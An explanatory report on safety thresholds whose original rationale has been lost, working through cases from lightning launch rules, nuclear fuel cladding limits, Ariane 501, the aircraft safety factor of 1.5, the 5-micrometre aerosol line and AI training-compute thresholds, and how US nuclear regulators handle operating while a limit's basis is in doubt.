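# Safety thresholds whose original rationale has been lost: keeping, relaxing or re-deriving them

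## What a safety threshold's rationale is and how it is lost

A safety threshold is a stated value of a measured quantity beyond which an activity must stop, change or get special approval. Such thresholds apply to rocket launches, nuclear reactors and, more recently, the training and release of AI models. Each threshold should have a rationale, which consists of the hazard it guards against, the derivation of its value, and the assumptions and data behind that derivation. The people working under a threshold often cannot say what its rationale is. This tends to come out when the threshold is binding, meaning that it prevents something the organisation wants to do, and somebody asks whether it could be changed. The organisation can then keep the value, relax it, or re-derive it from the hazard, present evidence and a stated margin. The sensible choice depends largely on which parts of the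 rationale have been lost.

### One threshold taken apart

American space launches follow weather rules called the lightning launch commit criteria. One rule in NASA's (2023) *Standard for Lightning Launch Commit Criteria for Space Flight* concerns the electric field near the ground, which sensors called field mills measure around the launch site. If any reading within 5 nautical miles of the flight path reaches 1,000 volts per metre, the launch operator must wait 15 minutes. Among other exceptions, a reading below 1,500 volts per metre does not require the wait if all clouds within 10 nautical miles of the flight path are transparent.

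The hazard is mostly lightning that the rocket itself sets off. Willett, Merceret and colleagues (2016) explain in *Rationales for the Lightning Launch Commit Criteria* that a large conducting object can trigger a discharge by moving quickly into a strong electric field, usually inside a cloud that is producing no natural lightning. Protecting most spacecraft against a strike would add too much cost and weight, so operators have to avoid these conditions. The field mills are on the ground, so they measure the danger in the cloud only indirectly.

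The rule contains three values (the field strength, the waiting time and the distance), and two of them have no stated derivation. Willett and his co-authors, most of them members of the scientific panel that drafts the rules, trace the 15 minutes and the 5 nautical miles to a 1988 committee report on the loss of the Atlas/Centaur-67 rocket in 1987. That report gave no specific rationale for either number, and nobody has since run experiments specifically to substantiate them. The panel has repeatedly reviewed such provisions and believes they are safe and not overly conservative, but concedes that often little data supports them directly. The 15 minutes and the 5 nautical miles are inherited thresholds, meaning values that an organisation carries over from an earlier system, programme or document without a new derivation.

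Without a derivation, nobody can state the margin either, which is the distance between the threshold and the value at which one expects harm. If the field aloft always fell to a harmless level within five minutes of the last high reading at the ground, a fifteen-minute wait would have a margin of ten minutes, but it would have none if the decay sometimes took twenty minutes.

A threshold's rationale also includes its validity range, the conditions under which its derivation holds. Much of the data behind the panel's statistical criteria comes from the area around Kennedy Space Center in Florida, and Willett and colleagues say that using particular waiting times and distances elsewhere remains uncertain. They mention storm clouds in New Mexico where the electric field inside the anvil grew stronger through a process that researchers have not observed in the Florida anvils they studied. All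 the US federal launch ranges nevertheless use the same rules, and NASA notes that organisations around the world have adopted them in whole or in part.

Apollo 12 and Atlas/Centaur-67 both triggered lightning on launch. Apollo 12 recovered, but Atlas/Centaur-67 was lost. According to NASA, no other launch vehicle in the United States has intercepted or triggered lightning since that loss and the rigorous application of the criteria that followed. This is decent evidence for the rules as a set, but weak evidence for the 15-minute wait in particular, because a ten-minute wait might well have produced the same record.

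So the hazard behind this rule is well understood, but two of its numbers have no stated basis. Whether the reason is lost therefore has to be asked separately for each part of the rule.

### Permission and proof

A waiver is formal permission to proceed without meeting a requirement, which still applies to everyone else. In what NASA calls tailoring, a programme instead adapts a requirement to its own circumstances, gets formal approval from a designated technical authority and documents the change. A compensatory measure is a temporary protection that an organisation adds while a limit or its basis is in doubt.

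The burden of proof determines whether someone must show that proceeding is safe or that it is unsafe. NASA puts it on the launch operator, who needs clear and convincing evidence at launch time that conditions violate none of the criteria. An operator who proposes an alternative criterion must also show, clearly and convincingly, that it is at least as safe as the existing one. This is a reasonable default, but it is awkward to apply to the 15-minute wait, because anyone proposing ten minutes would have to prove that it is as safe as fifteen when nobody has worked out how safe fifteen is.

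A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A threshold is normally one step in such an argument, and the setting determines the threshold's validity range.

In an AI developer's policy, a capability threshold is a level of AI ability that requires stronger safeguards or a halt. An evaluation gate is a test result that an AI model must meet, or stay below, before training or release may proceed. The test result is a measurable substitute for the capability people are worried about, roughly as a field mill's reading of the electric field is a substitute for the charge in a cloud.

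### Four conditions that people call "lost"

When someone says nobody knows why a limit exists, they may be describing any of four situations. These situations need separate names because they call for different work.

Some thresholds were **never derived**. Somebody needed a number and picked one by judgement, by negotiation or because it was round, so there is no derivation to find. The lightning panel's 15 minutes and 5 nautical miles may be examples. Both numbers are round, which suggests they were picked this way but doesn't prove it.

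**Unrecorded.** Somebody derived the value, but the working stayed in a notebook, a meeting or an engineer's memory and was lost as staff left. Of the four cases, only this one is strictly a loss. To an outsider, it looks the same as a value that nobody ever derived. For example, the 1988 committee may have had good grounds for its 15 minutes and not printed them.

Copying between documents can separate a threshold from its rationale even when somebody wrote the rationale down. When the lightning panel revised its rules in 2014, it moved all the explanations and examples from the definitions to a companion rationale document, published in 2016, to match the conventions of federal regulations. A reader who copies only the rules therefore gets the numbers without the reasons. NASA also warns that the 2016 document may not match the latest rules, because editing the rationale takes a long time.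 The surface-field criteria are among those that NASA changed in 2023.

A rationale is **outdated** when the reason is on record but its assumptions no longer hold, usually because of reuse across programmes. Armstrong, Pacheco Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution Toward Fuel Fragmentation*, traced an example through decades of tests on how nuclear fuel behaves when a reactor loses its coolant. Early studies of brittleness used a heating rate of 5°C per second. Argonne National Laboratory used that rate in its furnace tests, and later programmes at Studsvik, Halden and Oak Ridge adopted it from there, presumably because results at a common heating rate are easier to compare. The rate does not represent a real loss-of-coolant accident, so the resulting data may not apply to every accident scenario. The heating rate is a test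 condition, not a threshold, but thresholds are passed between programmes in the same way.

**Unconsulted.** Someone knows the reason, perhaps a supplier, a retired engineer or a colleague in another department, but the people making the decision do not ask. This category also includes reasons recorded in an archive too large to search, because nobody reads the file.

*The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) shows how much of a safety threshold's rationale can be found in its original records. US rules limit the cladding, the metal tubes around reactor fuel, to 1204°C and 17% oxidation during a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA). Hot steam oxidises the cladding and makes it brittle, and cladding that shatters could block the flow of cooling water. Hache and Chung went back to the documents of a 1973 rule-making hearing to find out why the limits were set at those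 values.

The commissioners set the temperature limit mainly to keep the cladding ductile, meaning able to deform without breaking, whatever the load, because they did not believe anyone could calculate all the stresses in a real accident. One of the two sets of experiments in the record consisted of quench tests, which plunge hot oxidised cladding into water. Samples that were free to move survived these tests by a wide margin. The commissioners called the results reassuring but declined to rely on them. An engineer who mistook the quench tests for the rationale would conclude that the temperature limit was stricter than necessary.

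Regulatory staff first suggested that the brittle layers should make up no more than 0.44 of the original wall thickness, a figure that came from tests in which experimenters crushed short rings of oxidised cladding. They then switched to a limit of 17% oxidation, calculated with the Baker-Just equation, because that combination was conservative compared with the 0.44. The 17% has its intended meaning only with that equation, so anyone who copies it into another document and calculates oxidation a different way is applying a different limit.

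### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reports the findings of the inquiry board, which Lions chaired. Engineers often cite the case when they discuss forgotten assumptions, but accounts of it are often too simple.

The trouble began in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures a rocket's orientation and movement. Ariane 5 carried two, one active and one in reserve, with identical hardware and software taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Part of that software, the alignment function, works out the unit's orientation while the rocket stands still on the pad. Its results are meaningless after liftoff, but on flight 501 the function was designed to keep running for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

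The designers of Ariane 4 had a good reason to let alignment continue after the inertial unit switched to flight mode. The switch came 9 seconds before the engines were due to start, and at 5 seconds before, the launcher began operations that took several hours to reset. If the countdown stopped between those two points, the launch team wanted to resume it quickly, because repeating the alignment would take 45 minutes or more and could mean missing a short launch window. They therefore let alignment run for 50 seconds after the switch, the time the ground equipment needed to take back full control. The feature proved useful once, on Flight 33 in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it for commonality. The board presumed this was because changing software that worked well on Ariane 4 seemed unwise.

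While it ran, the function calculated the horizontal bias, a quantity related to horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit and the conversion failed. The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error. The reserve unit stopped 36.7 seconds into the sequence, and the active one stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

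The designers had anticipated this type of error. Their analysis found seven variables at risk, and they protected four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because the computer had a maximum workload target of 80%. Lions gives no reason for the 80% figure. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) mentions it as an efficiency consideration but doesn't give a reason for it either. Targets like this commonly leave spare capacity for peaks in demand, but it is unknown whether anyone derived this one, so it would be wrong to call its rationale lost.

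The designers chose those three variables because they believed each either was physically limited or had a large margin. They were wrong about horizontal bias. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this belief, and it found that nobody had fully understood what values the variable could take if alignment continued after lift-off. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

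The board saw no direct reference to a justification in the source code. Partners at several contractual levels had made the decision together, so it was not secret, but the project had so much documentation that the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review".

The rationale for the 50-second alignment period is *outdated*. The board could still explain it in full more than ten years later, but the explanation did not apply to Ariane 5. The rationale for leaving the variable unprotected is also *outdated*, since Ariane 4's trajectory did keep the value within range. It is *unconsulted* as well, meaning that it was available but nobody looked at it. The project's reviews involved all the major partners and outside experts, yet they never fully analysed the software's limitations. *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) describes the vital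 information about the original assumption as "simply lost". By the board's account that is an overstatement, although the effect was much the same for an outside reviewer.

One contributor to a discussion of the accident on a University of Bielefeld website instead blames a failure to capture the requirements of Ariane 5. He argues that switching alignment off at lift-off would have prevented the accident, but that only someone who had captured those requirements correctly could have known to do it. He has a point, because even a perfect record of Ariane 4's reasons would have achieved nothing unless somebody compared it with the new rocket. The board's own complaint falls between the two explanations. It was that the unit's specification did not state the operational restrictions that followed from its design, which this report calls a validity range, and that stating them would have exposed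 the mismatch with Ariane 5's trajectory.

Testing could have caught the error too. The board concluded that feeding the unit simulated signals for the Ariane 5 trajectory on the ground was feasible and would have revealed the fault. Nobody did this, and in 1992 the project decided to leave the real units out of its full flight simulations, partly because it considered them already qualified. Ariane 4's flight record must have made that easier to accept. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* counts 113 successful launches and three failures between 1988 and 2003, a period that extends past the accident. But every launch followed an Ariane 4 trajectory, so none tested the assumption that failed.

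The board recommended that the project identify the implicit assumptions in its flight software and give justification documents the same attention as code. ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* promised to act on all of the recommendations, including by re-examining all the software embedded in equipment. Engineers usually cite Chesterton's fence, the maxim that nobody should remove a barrier before learning why it is there, as a warning against hasty removal. The Ariane 5 project, however, lost its rocket because it kept a feature that it no longer needed.

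## Finding out where a threshold came from

To tell which of the four conditions applies, someone has to find out who first wrote the number down and what they were trying to prevent.

### How to search

The search works backwards from the current rule:

1. Find the earliest document that contains the number. Note the units and the method of measurement or calculation too, since these are part of the limit, as with the 17% for fuel cladding.
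2. Follow revisions and citations back from there. At each step, check that the older document uses the number for the same purpose.
3. Look for test data, minutes and letters from the period just before the number first appears. Reasons often never reach the formal report.
4. Ask former staff, including the supplier's. Treat what they remember as a lead until a document supports it, because people can remember a plausible reason as confidently as the real one.
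5. Compare sister systems that face the same hazard. If they use a different value, ask why. If they use the same one, find out whether they worked it out themselves, because ten copies of a number are no better evidence than one.
6. Assign a condition to each part of the rationale: never derived, unrecorded, outdated or unconsulted.

### The aircraft factor of 1.5

An aircraft structure must survive its ultimate load, which is 1.5 times the limit load, the largest load designers expect it to meet in service. The 1.5 is called the ultimate factor of safety and is legally binding in the United States. Muller and Schmid (1978), in *Factor of Safety*, described its history as largely unknown even among engineers who used it often. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, found much the same among engineers they had worked with, who tended to learn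 the factor on the job.

Muller and Schmid, who worked at a US Air Force laboratory, traced the number. It became a general requirement of the US Army Air Corps in March 1934, when the Air Corps put it in its handbook for aeroplane designers, but it had already appeared in a 1930 rule about horizontal tails. The Air Corps considered its existing tail loads arbitrary and too low for many aircraft, so engineers began calculating the tail load needed to balance the aircraft at each angle of attack, adjusting it for speed and adding 50 percent.

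Until then engineers had generally assumed a factor of 2.0, which Muller and Schmid regard as more of an opinion, based on limited operational data. Flight tests undermined that assumption. In 1930 a PW-9 fighter with a design load of 12 g reached 9 g during a programme of load measurements, so the real factor on that flight was only 1.33. A factor of 2.0 would have limited the aircraft to 6 g.

The same programme supplied what little evidence there was for 1.5. Measured tail loads were about two-thirds of the design load. The engineers who first reported the results assumed a factor of 2.0. Twice the measured load was four-thirds of the existing design load, so they concluded that the requirement should go up. Others assumed a factor of 1.5. One and a half times the measured load equalled the existing design load, so they treated the same data as support for 1.5. Each group's conclusion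 depended on the factor it had assumed, and Muller and Schmid conclude that neither value could be shown statistically.

People changed their minds mostly because of experience. A. Epstein, who worked on structural requirements for the Air Corps at the time, recalled that aircraft regularly flew at two-thirds or more of their ultimate load factor without structural damage. This was a reasonable argument that 2.0 was more than they needed, but it was weak evidence for the exact value, like the launch record behind the 15-minute lightning wait.

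Convenience also influenced the choice. The Navy used several factors, while an Air Corps study recommended a single one and proposed 1.5 because the tail rule had already set a precedent. F. R. Shanley, who worked on the civil rules, favoured 1.5 because it allowed higher loads in normal flying than 2.0 did and imposed no penalty on existing aircraft.

The value of 1.5 was never derived, but there is a fair record of how people chose it, though from only a few sources. Epstein called its origin an opinion about what was representative of service flying. Muller and Schmid relied almost entirely on histories by Epstein, Shanley and a regional office of the civil aviation authority, and knew of no other specific sources.

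### The aluminium story

Some engineers instead trace the 1.5 to the aluminium alloy of the period, which broke at about 1.5 times the stress at which it began to deform permanently. An aircraft that flew without permanent deformation therefore had a factor of about 1.5 against breaking. *White Paper on Factors of Safety*, written for NASA by Raju, Stadler and colleagues (2012), repeats this account and names the alloy as 17ST.

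The strength figures don't support the idea that the 1.5 factor came from the ratio of aluminum's breaking strength to its yield strength. *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (Modlin and Zipay, 2014) reproduces 1940 handbook values for 17ST sheet, which broke at 55,000 pounds per square inch and yielded at 32,000, a ratio of 1.72. The ratio for a newer alloy, 24ST, was about 1.55, but that alloy was only coming into use when the Air Corps adopted the general factor, and the tail rule was older still. Epstein recalled that the new alloy supported the decision but did not cause it.

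In 1939 this mistake led the head of the structures branch at Wright Field, the Air Corps engineering centre, to seriously consider reducing the factor. Newer alloys yielded at stresses closer to their breaking point, and he took the factor to be the ratio between the two, so a smaller factor seemed justified. The reduction did not go ahead once someone explained that the factor was tied to many uncertainties, including fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis and variations in the thickness of the metal.

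That explanation was sensible, but the Air Corps hadn't arrived at 1.5 that way. Engineers still disagree about what the factor covers. Raju and colleagues say it covers uncertainty in the analysis but not uncertainty about external loads. Zipay and colleagues say nearly the opposite, that it is there partly for loads above the expected maximum and does not cover errors in analysis. More archive work probably won't settle the disagreement, because nothing in the history suggests that the people who chose 1.5 divided it among hazards.

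NASA's safety factor of 1.4 for spacecraft has a clearer origin. According to Modlin and Zipay, it came from an Air Force study of the booster for the X-20, a planned spaceplane. Engineers chose a factor of 1.4 against breaking together with 1.1 against yielding, and they intended the pair for that booster only. NASA programmes later accepted the 1.4 with a yield factor of 1.0 instead of 1.1.

A factor of 2.0 for untested structures spread in a similar way. Early in the Space Shuttle programme, engineers agreed to it for modifications to certain Air Force payloads that had already passed tests at ultimate load. Others in the payload community then adopted it, often as an unofficial rule for structures that nobody had tested. An engineer who found the original agreement would see that it didn't cover those cases, which is why step 2 involves checking the purpose as well as the number.

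### The 5-micrometre line

Guidance on infectious disease long divided exhaled particles into droplets, which soon fall to the ground, and aerosols, which stay in the air. The usual dividing line was a diameter of 5 micrometres. Randall and colleagues (2021) traced the history of this division in *How did we get here* and found that people had merged two different quantities.

Health authorities ended up using 5 micrometres as the size below which a particle stays airborne, but the figure came from work on a different question. Inhaled particles smaller than around 5 micrometres can travel deep into the lungs, which matters for tuberculosis because the bacteria generally have to get that far to start an infection. William Wells had studied which particles stay airborne in the 1930s, by comparing how quickly drops fall with how quickly they evaporate. He found that drops larger than roughly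 100 micrometres reach the ground before they dry out.

In still air, small particles fall at a speed roughly proportional to the square of their diameter, so a 100-micrometre drop falls about 400 times as fast as a 5-micrometre one. Many particles between those sizes can stay airborne, although the guidance classed them as droplets that would fall out of the air. Randall and colleagues argue that such confusions slowed the recognition that COVID-19 spreads through the air.

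This case is harder to catch than the 1.5 because good research supports 5 micrometres as a limit for reaching the deep lung. No one derived it as a limit for staying airborne, but someone who asked only whether the number had evidence behind it would have found plenty and stopped there.

### Training-compute thresholds

Several AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, measured in operations (individual arithmetic steps). US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order contained no derivation of that figure, which was meant to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce set technical conditions.

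President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its threshold is still in use. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. Both states inherited the figure from the order, where it first appeared, and neither law derives it from a hazard.

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities, which brings extra duties. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can change the figure. The Commission briefly explained that the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, whose capabilities people did not yet understand well. This is a rationale of sorts, but it is based on a list of models rather than a level of harm. It also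 becomes outdated once ordinary models need as much computation as the leading ones did in 2023.

The European figure is one-tenth of the American one. Both could be right, since they trigger different duties. But nobody can check one against the other, because neither comes with a published relationship between operations and harm.

The texts alone can't show whether the 10^26 threshold was never derived or the reasoning just wasn't recorded. A plausible guess is that the drafters wanted a round number just above the training compute of the largest models of 2023, so that the rule would apply to the next generation. This fits the dates, but that is weak evidence, since the aluminium story roughly fit the dates too. Minutes or interviews with the order's drafters would be better evidence.

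*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong. Early regulation focused on pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. Since then, reinforcement learning, a further kind of training, and test-time compute, which a model uses while working on an answer, have become more important. A developer can therefore make a model considerably more capable without much more pre-training. California's law addresses part of this problem by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, but it does not count test-time compute.

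Brundage and colleagues also explain why regulators like such thresholds. An imperfect proxy is often easier to administer and communicate than a direct measure of capability, and it lets companies predict more easily whether a rule will apply to them. Brundage and colleagues want any threshold that triggers an audit to be adjustable, because a measure that works today may work less well in a year.

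This seems a fair defence of a number that decides who must file a report or undergo an audit, where predictability matters a lot and a mistake mostly results in paperwork or a missed inspection. It would be a poor defence if somebody later took 10^26 as a safe amount of training. Developers' own capability thresholds need a different kind of support.

### Rebuilding the reasons for a nuclear plant

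US nuclear utilities have had to do this kind of research for whole power plants. In the mid-1980s, inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) repeatedly found that utilities had not maintained their plants' design bases, which are the functions that equipment must perform and the values that its designers had to respect. Utilities were modifying plants without firmly understanding how much margin they had. Imbro (1991) reports several of these findings in *An Assessment of Design Control Practices and Design Reconstitution Programs*, written for the NRC.

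At Turkey Point in Florida, valves in the auxiliary feedwater system ran on compressed air, with nitrogen as a backup. Operating procedures and training assumed that the nitrogen would last 15 to 20 minutes, but nobody had tested this. When staff did, the nitrogen lasted 6 to 7 minutes. Someone had also reset the low-nitrogen alarm from 1,000 to 500 pounds per square inch without an adequate safety evaluation.

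The NRC had approved a design for Arkansas Nuclear One that used check valves, which let steam flow only one way, to prevent a single failure from affecting both steam generators. The utility removed the valves from the design because of operational concerns, without considering the other effects. If a steam line had broken and one vital power supply had failed, both steam generators could have blown down and lost their emergency feedwater.

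Findings like these, and a wish to control plant modifications better, led many utilities to start what Imbro calls design-document reconstitution programmes. His team visited six utilities and one reactor supplier in 1989 to see how they were running them. Most utilities began with a pilot on two or three systems. They gathered scattered information into one document for each system, or for a topic such as electrical separation, with references to the supporting calculations and drawings. One utility hired its reactor supplier to write 18 documents covering every accident analysis in the plant's safety report, then checked the assumptions against the plant and, where possible, against test results and operating procedures.

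Imbro seems to like best the approach that started with a template. Engineers listed the functions a system had to perform and the documents that should exist to support them, then looked for those documents. This makes gaps visible, whereas someone who only collects what is in the archive may never notice a missing calculation. Only one of the six utilities had done this systematically.

Some utilities and Imbro's team also disagreed about what the programmes were meant to recover. Federal regulations define design bases as functions and controlling values, so these utilities concluded that they did not need the supporting analyses. Imbro's team thought that a fully documented design needed them. On the narrower reading, a utility could have complete design bases and still be unable to explain any of the values in them.

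Imbro warns that reconstitution can be extremely costly and must be balanced against the gain in safety, and he expects a well-managed programme to take three to four years. *Design basis documentation program*, an industry overview, describes a "massive effort" across many plants but argues that a well-planned programme can soon pay for itself. One utility with a newer plant, however, paid a contractor for a pilot, judged the result to be little more than an embellished system description, and dropped the idea for its systems.

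Even the utilities that persisted couldn't recover everything. One found a lot of detailed information but could not trace the basis for it or determine the design margins. It did find some of the reasoning in meeting minutes, letters and notes of telephone conferences. Another completed its document on electrical distribution without complete short-circuit calculations for the emergency power system.

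Some plants never had their own calculation. In one of Imbro's examples, designers sized a pressure relief tank by scaling up the volume of an earlier plant's tank in proportion to reactor power. Any derivation of the original volume would be in the other plant's records. The suppliers and architects who might remember how a value was chosen were losing staff too, so the longer a utility waited, the harder it became to recover the reasoning.

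A searcher may also find that the reason has nothing to do with safety. For example, designers may size the heat exchanger that cools a shut-down reactor so that refuelling can start within, say, 24 hours, because a long outage costs money. Imbro still wants such reasons documented, because they are sometimes what limits the design, and ignoring them could affect whether a system works when it is needed.

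The problem continued after these programmes. In 1997 an NRC executive requested a study to help the agency understand the design issues that plants were reporting. The study became NRC's *Causes and Significance of Design-Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*.

### When to stop

Imbro's team wanted utilities to have accurate versions of the essential documents, such as those that support the limits in a plant's technical specifications and those that operators need to respond quickly to events. It did not ask them to rebuild every missing document. For other equipment, test data could be enough. If thousands of calculations for pipe supports were missing, for example, engineers could reanalyse a sufficient sample to show that the margins were adequate. But if someone later proposed a modification that affected a particular support, they should reanalyse that one unless a valid analysis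 already existed.

The search for a threshold's origin is worth continuing while a specific lead could change the decision, such as a cited test report that nobody has located or a retired engineer whom nobody has called. It makes sense to stop once the remaining documents only cite each other, or once deriving the threshold again would take less work than following the next lead. A threshold that limits what people want to do usually justifies a longer search than one that nobody wants to cross.

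A failed search shows that certain people looked in certain places and did not find a reason for the threshold. If the minutes are complete and show that a committee adopted the number without giving a reason, *never derived* is a fair conclusion. If the minutes are missing, the searcher can't distinguish *never derived* from *unrecorded* and should say so.

Sometimes even good records don't explain how a threshold was derived. Muller and Schmid found a relatively complete history of how the US military came to require a factor of safety of 1.25 for missiles, up to the specification it published in 1959. But they could not find a well-defined derivation of the value in the records at Wright Field, and thought the value had probably emerged by trial and error.

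None of these outcomes is evidence that the hazard is absent. Arkansas Nuclear One, for example, needed its check valves whether or not anyone at the utility could have found the page explaining why they were there.

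## Operating while the reason is unknown

The search for a threshold's origin can easily take longer than the decision that prompted it allows. Nuclear plants, for example, kept running while utilities spent years reconstituting their design bases.

Two US agencies have formal procedures for operating while a safety analysis may be wrong. The Department of Energy (DOE) owns nuclear research and weapons facilities that contractors run, and the NRC licenses commercial reactors. Their procedures are not specific to lost rationales, so they fit such cases imperfectly. Under both, the limit stays in force while people investigate, even if nobody can explain it. A DOE contractor cannot authorise even a temporary departure from a facility's technical safety requirements, which contain its operating limits.

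### The Department of Energy's four steps

Each DOE nuclear facility has a documented safety analysis, which describes its hazards and the controls for them. A potential inadequacy in this analysis is a sign that it may be wrong or may not cover the worst case. For example, the analysis might list three pumps when the facility has two, or rest on an invalid assumption.

A federal regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Unreviewed safety question process*, requires the contractor to take four steps. The deadlines come from DOE's *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (2022), which is advisory, but DOE must approve the procedures contractors write.

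Before the first step, the contractor has up to seven days to confirm that the problem is credible. DOE doesn't want the contractor to spend that time working out how serious the problem is.

1. **Make the facility safe.** The contractor does this immediately and decides what counts as safe. It might stop some of the work, post a fire watch if the fire protection is in doubt, or put the facility into a mode where the hazard does not arise. It does not need DOE's approval for these restrictions, but DOE can order more.
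2. **Notify DOE.** The notice should be in writing and list the restrictions.
3. **Determine whether there is an unreviewed safety question.** The contractor has another seven days to answer six questions. They ask whether an accident or equipment malfunction that the analysis covers could become more likely or more harmful, and whether a new type of either could occur. The contractor answers as if somebody were now proposing the existing condition as a modification. If every answer is no, the contractor could have approved the condition itself. Otherwise the matter goes to DOE.
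4. **Evaluate the safety of the situation.** The contractor must submit this evaluation before it lifts any restriction. If step 3 found an unreviewed safety question, the evaluation is due within 30 days and DOE has to approve it. There is no recommended deadline if the facility is already in a mode where the hazard does not arise.

The burden of proof is on the contractor throughout. It can impose restrictions on the basis of a credible doubt but needs an analysis to remove them. The deadlines are also sensibly arranged, because a contractor that has removed the hazard can take its time over the analysis.

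DOE's process used to include a seventh question, which asked whether a change could reduce a margin of safety. In *Margin of Safety Definition and Examples used in Safety Basis Documents*, Beaulieu (2013) complained that the regulation did not define the term. His example is a building limited to 423 pounds of explosives. Its designers used a safety factor of 1.5, so the structure should withstand about 635 pounds, and the margin is the range between that load and the limit. If the design document disappeared, staff would still know the limit but could not tell whether 450 pounds was dangerous.

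Under DOE's guidance at the time, reviewers were to look through the other safety documents if the basis for a control stated no margin. Beaulieu wanted margins written down explicitly, because reviewers would treat implicit ones inconsistently. The 2022 guide dropped the question about reduced margins, although DOE's undated online definition, *Unreviewed Safety Question (USQ)*, still includes a reduced margin. The change spares contractors a question they often couldn't answer, but it also removes a chance for somebody to notice that the margin is unknown.

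The guide briefly discusses lost design bases. A team that reconstructs them may find dozens of undocumented values. DOE does not expect the contractor to run the four steps for every one, so the team should have a quick way to separate routine gaps from those that need all four. If many serious problems appear at once, the contractor might reasonably shut down, or agree with DOE on an order for handling them, unless there is an imminent hazard.

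A missing rationale is a reason to investigate, and it becomes a potential inadequacy once there is credible reason to think the analysis is wrong. Under DOE's scheme, the untested assumption about Turkey Point's nitrogen supply would have been a gap to assess, and the deadlines for responding would have started with the test that disproved it.

### The NRC's operability determinations

A commercial reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which set the minimum performance that equipment needs for safe operation. According to NRC's *operability guidance*, if the plant doesn't meet one of these conditions, the utility must shut the reactor down or take whatever remedial action the specifications permit. When someone finds a problem with a pump or valve, the utility therefore urgently needs to know whether it is operable, meaning able to perform its safety function.

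A senior reactor operator on the current shift decides whether the equipment is operable. NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), the manual chapter that inspectors use to review these decisions, allows engineers to prepare the analysis, but the operator has to approve it. The operator has to classify the equipment as either operable or inoperable, because there is no category for equipment whose status is still unknown.

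The utility presumes that equipment is operable unless a condition substantively affects how the equipment works. A question or concern alone does not remove that presumption. Even when there is such a condition, the utility can keep the equipment in service if it provides a further basis for doing so. The standard is reasonable assurance, which requires a high degree of confidence but not certainty.

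The chapter sets no deadline in hours or days. The utility should assess a problem without undue delay, collect any information that could change the answer, and then decide promptly. An earlier edition, NRC (2015), had separate headings for immediate and prompt determinations. NRC's *GL 91-18 Assistance Navigator Guidance* outlines the older scheme, in which the utility made a quick decision first and then supported it with a fuller one.

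The burden of proof falls first on whoever doubts the equipment, who must show a substantive effect before the utility has to justify keeping it in service. An inspector who challenges the operator's determination should bring credible technical evidence that is new or different from what the utility considered.

This is a reasonable way to treat equipment, because regular tests support the presumption. It works less well for a limit whose derivation is missing, because a test showing that a pump delivers its specified flow doesn't show that this flow is enough to cool the reactor. According to the chapter, design-basis reconstitution can reveal conditions that challenge the presumption, but someone has to do that work, and passing the tests will never prompt it.

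### Temporary protections and the change test

Under the NRC's procedure, a utility can use compensatory measures to keep equipment operable, to watch for further decline or to make inoperable equipment operable again. These measures should be simple, be documented and place little burden on operators. For example, an operator may do by hand what a system normally does automatically.

Temporary protections can create hazards of their own. For example, propping open a door to cool an overheated electrical room might also defeat a fire barrier. If a measure temporarily changes the plant or its procedures, the utility must therefore apply 10 CFR 50.59, the regulation that determines which changes it may make without prior NRC approval. The utility applies this test to the measure and its side effects. It assesses the original problem, in this case the overheated equipment, separately in an operability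 determination.

A utility needs prior approval to permanently replace a method of evaluation described in its safety report, but for an interim operability determination it can use a newer method without going through 50.59, as long as the method is technically appropriate and consistent with any regulation or licence condition that specifies one. If it uses a best-estimate method, it should compare the results with those of the approved method to make sure the new method does not overstate performance.

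This flexibility is useful when the original calculation is missing, but it could mislead people if the limit only makes sense with one method, as with the 17% oxidation limit for fuel cladding.

The NRC reviews only a sample of these decisions. Since July 2026, its *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2026) has budgeted for 13 to 19 reviews a year at a site with one reactor. The January version budgeted for 15 to 21.

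The change test may soon be revised. NRC (2026) endorsed a risk-informed method in June as an acceptable alternative to the 50.59 criteria. The agency is also undertaking a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, according to NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists February 2027 for the final rule.

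### Waiving a limit and changing it

Changing a limit affects every later operation, so it needs a new derivation. For a waiver, an organisation only has to show that one activity is acceptable for a certain time with certain protections. That is much easier, so an organisation in a hurry will tend to prefer a waiver even when it wants a different limit.

The NRC tells utilities to seek a licence amendment if there is time. If there isn't, a utility can ask for enforcement discretion, where the agency agrees not to enforce the requirement temporarily. Discretion is for unexpected, temporary problems where compliance would do no good or would cause harm, for example by forcing a shutdown during severe weather when the electrical grid is already strained.

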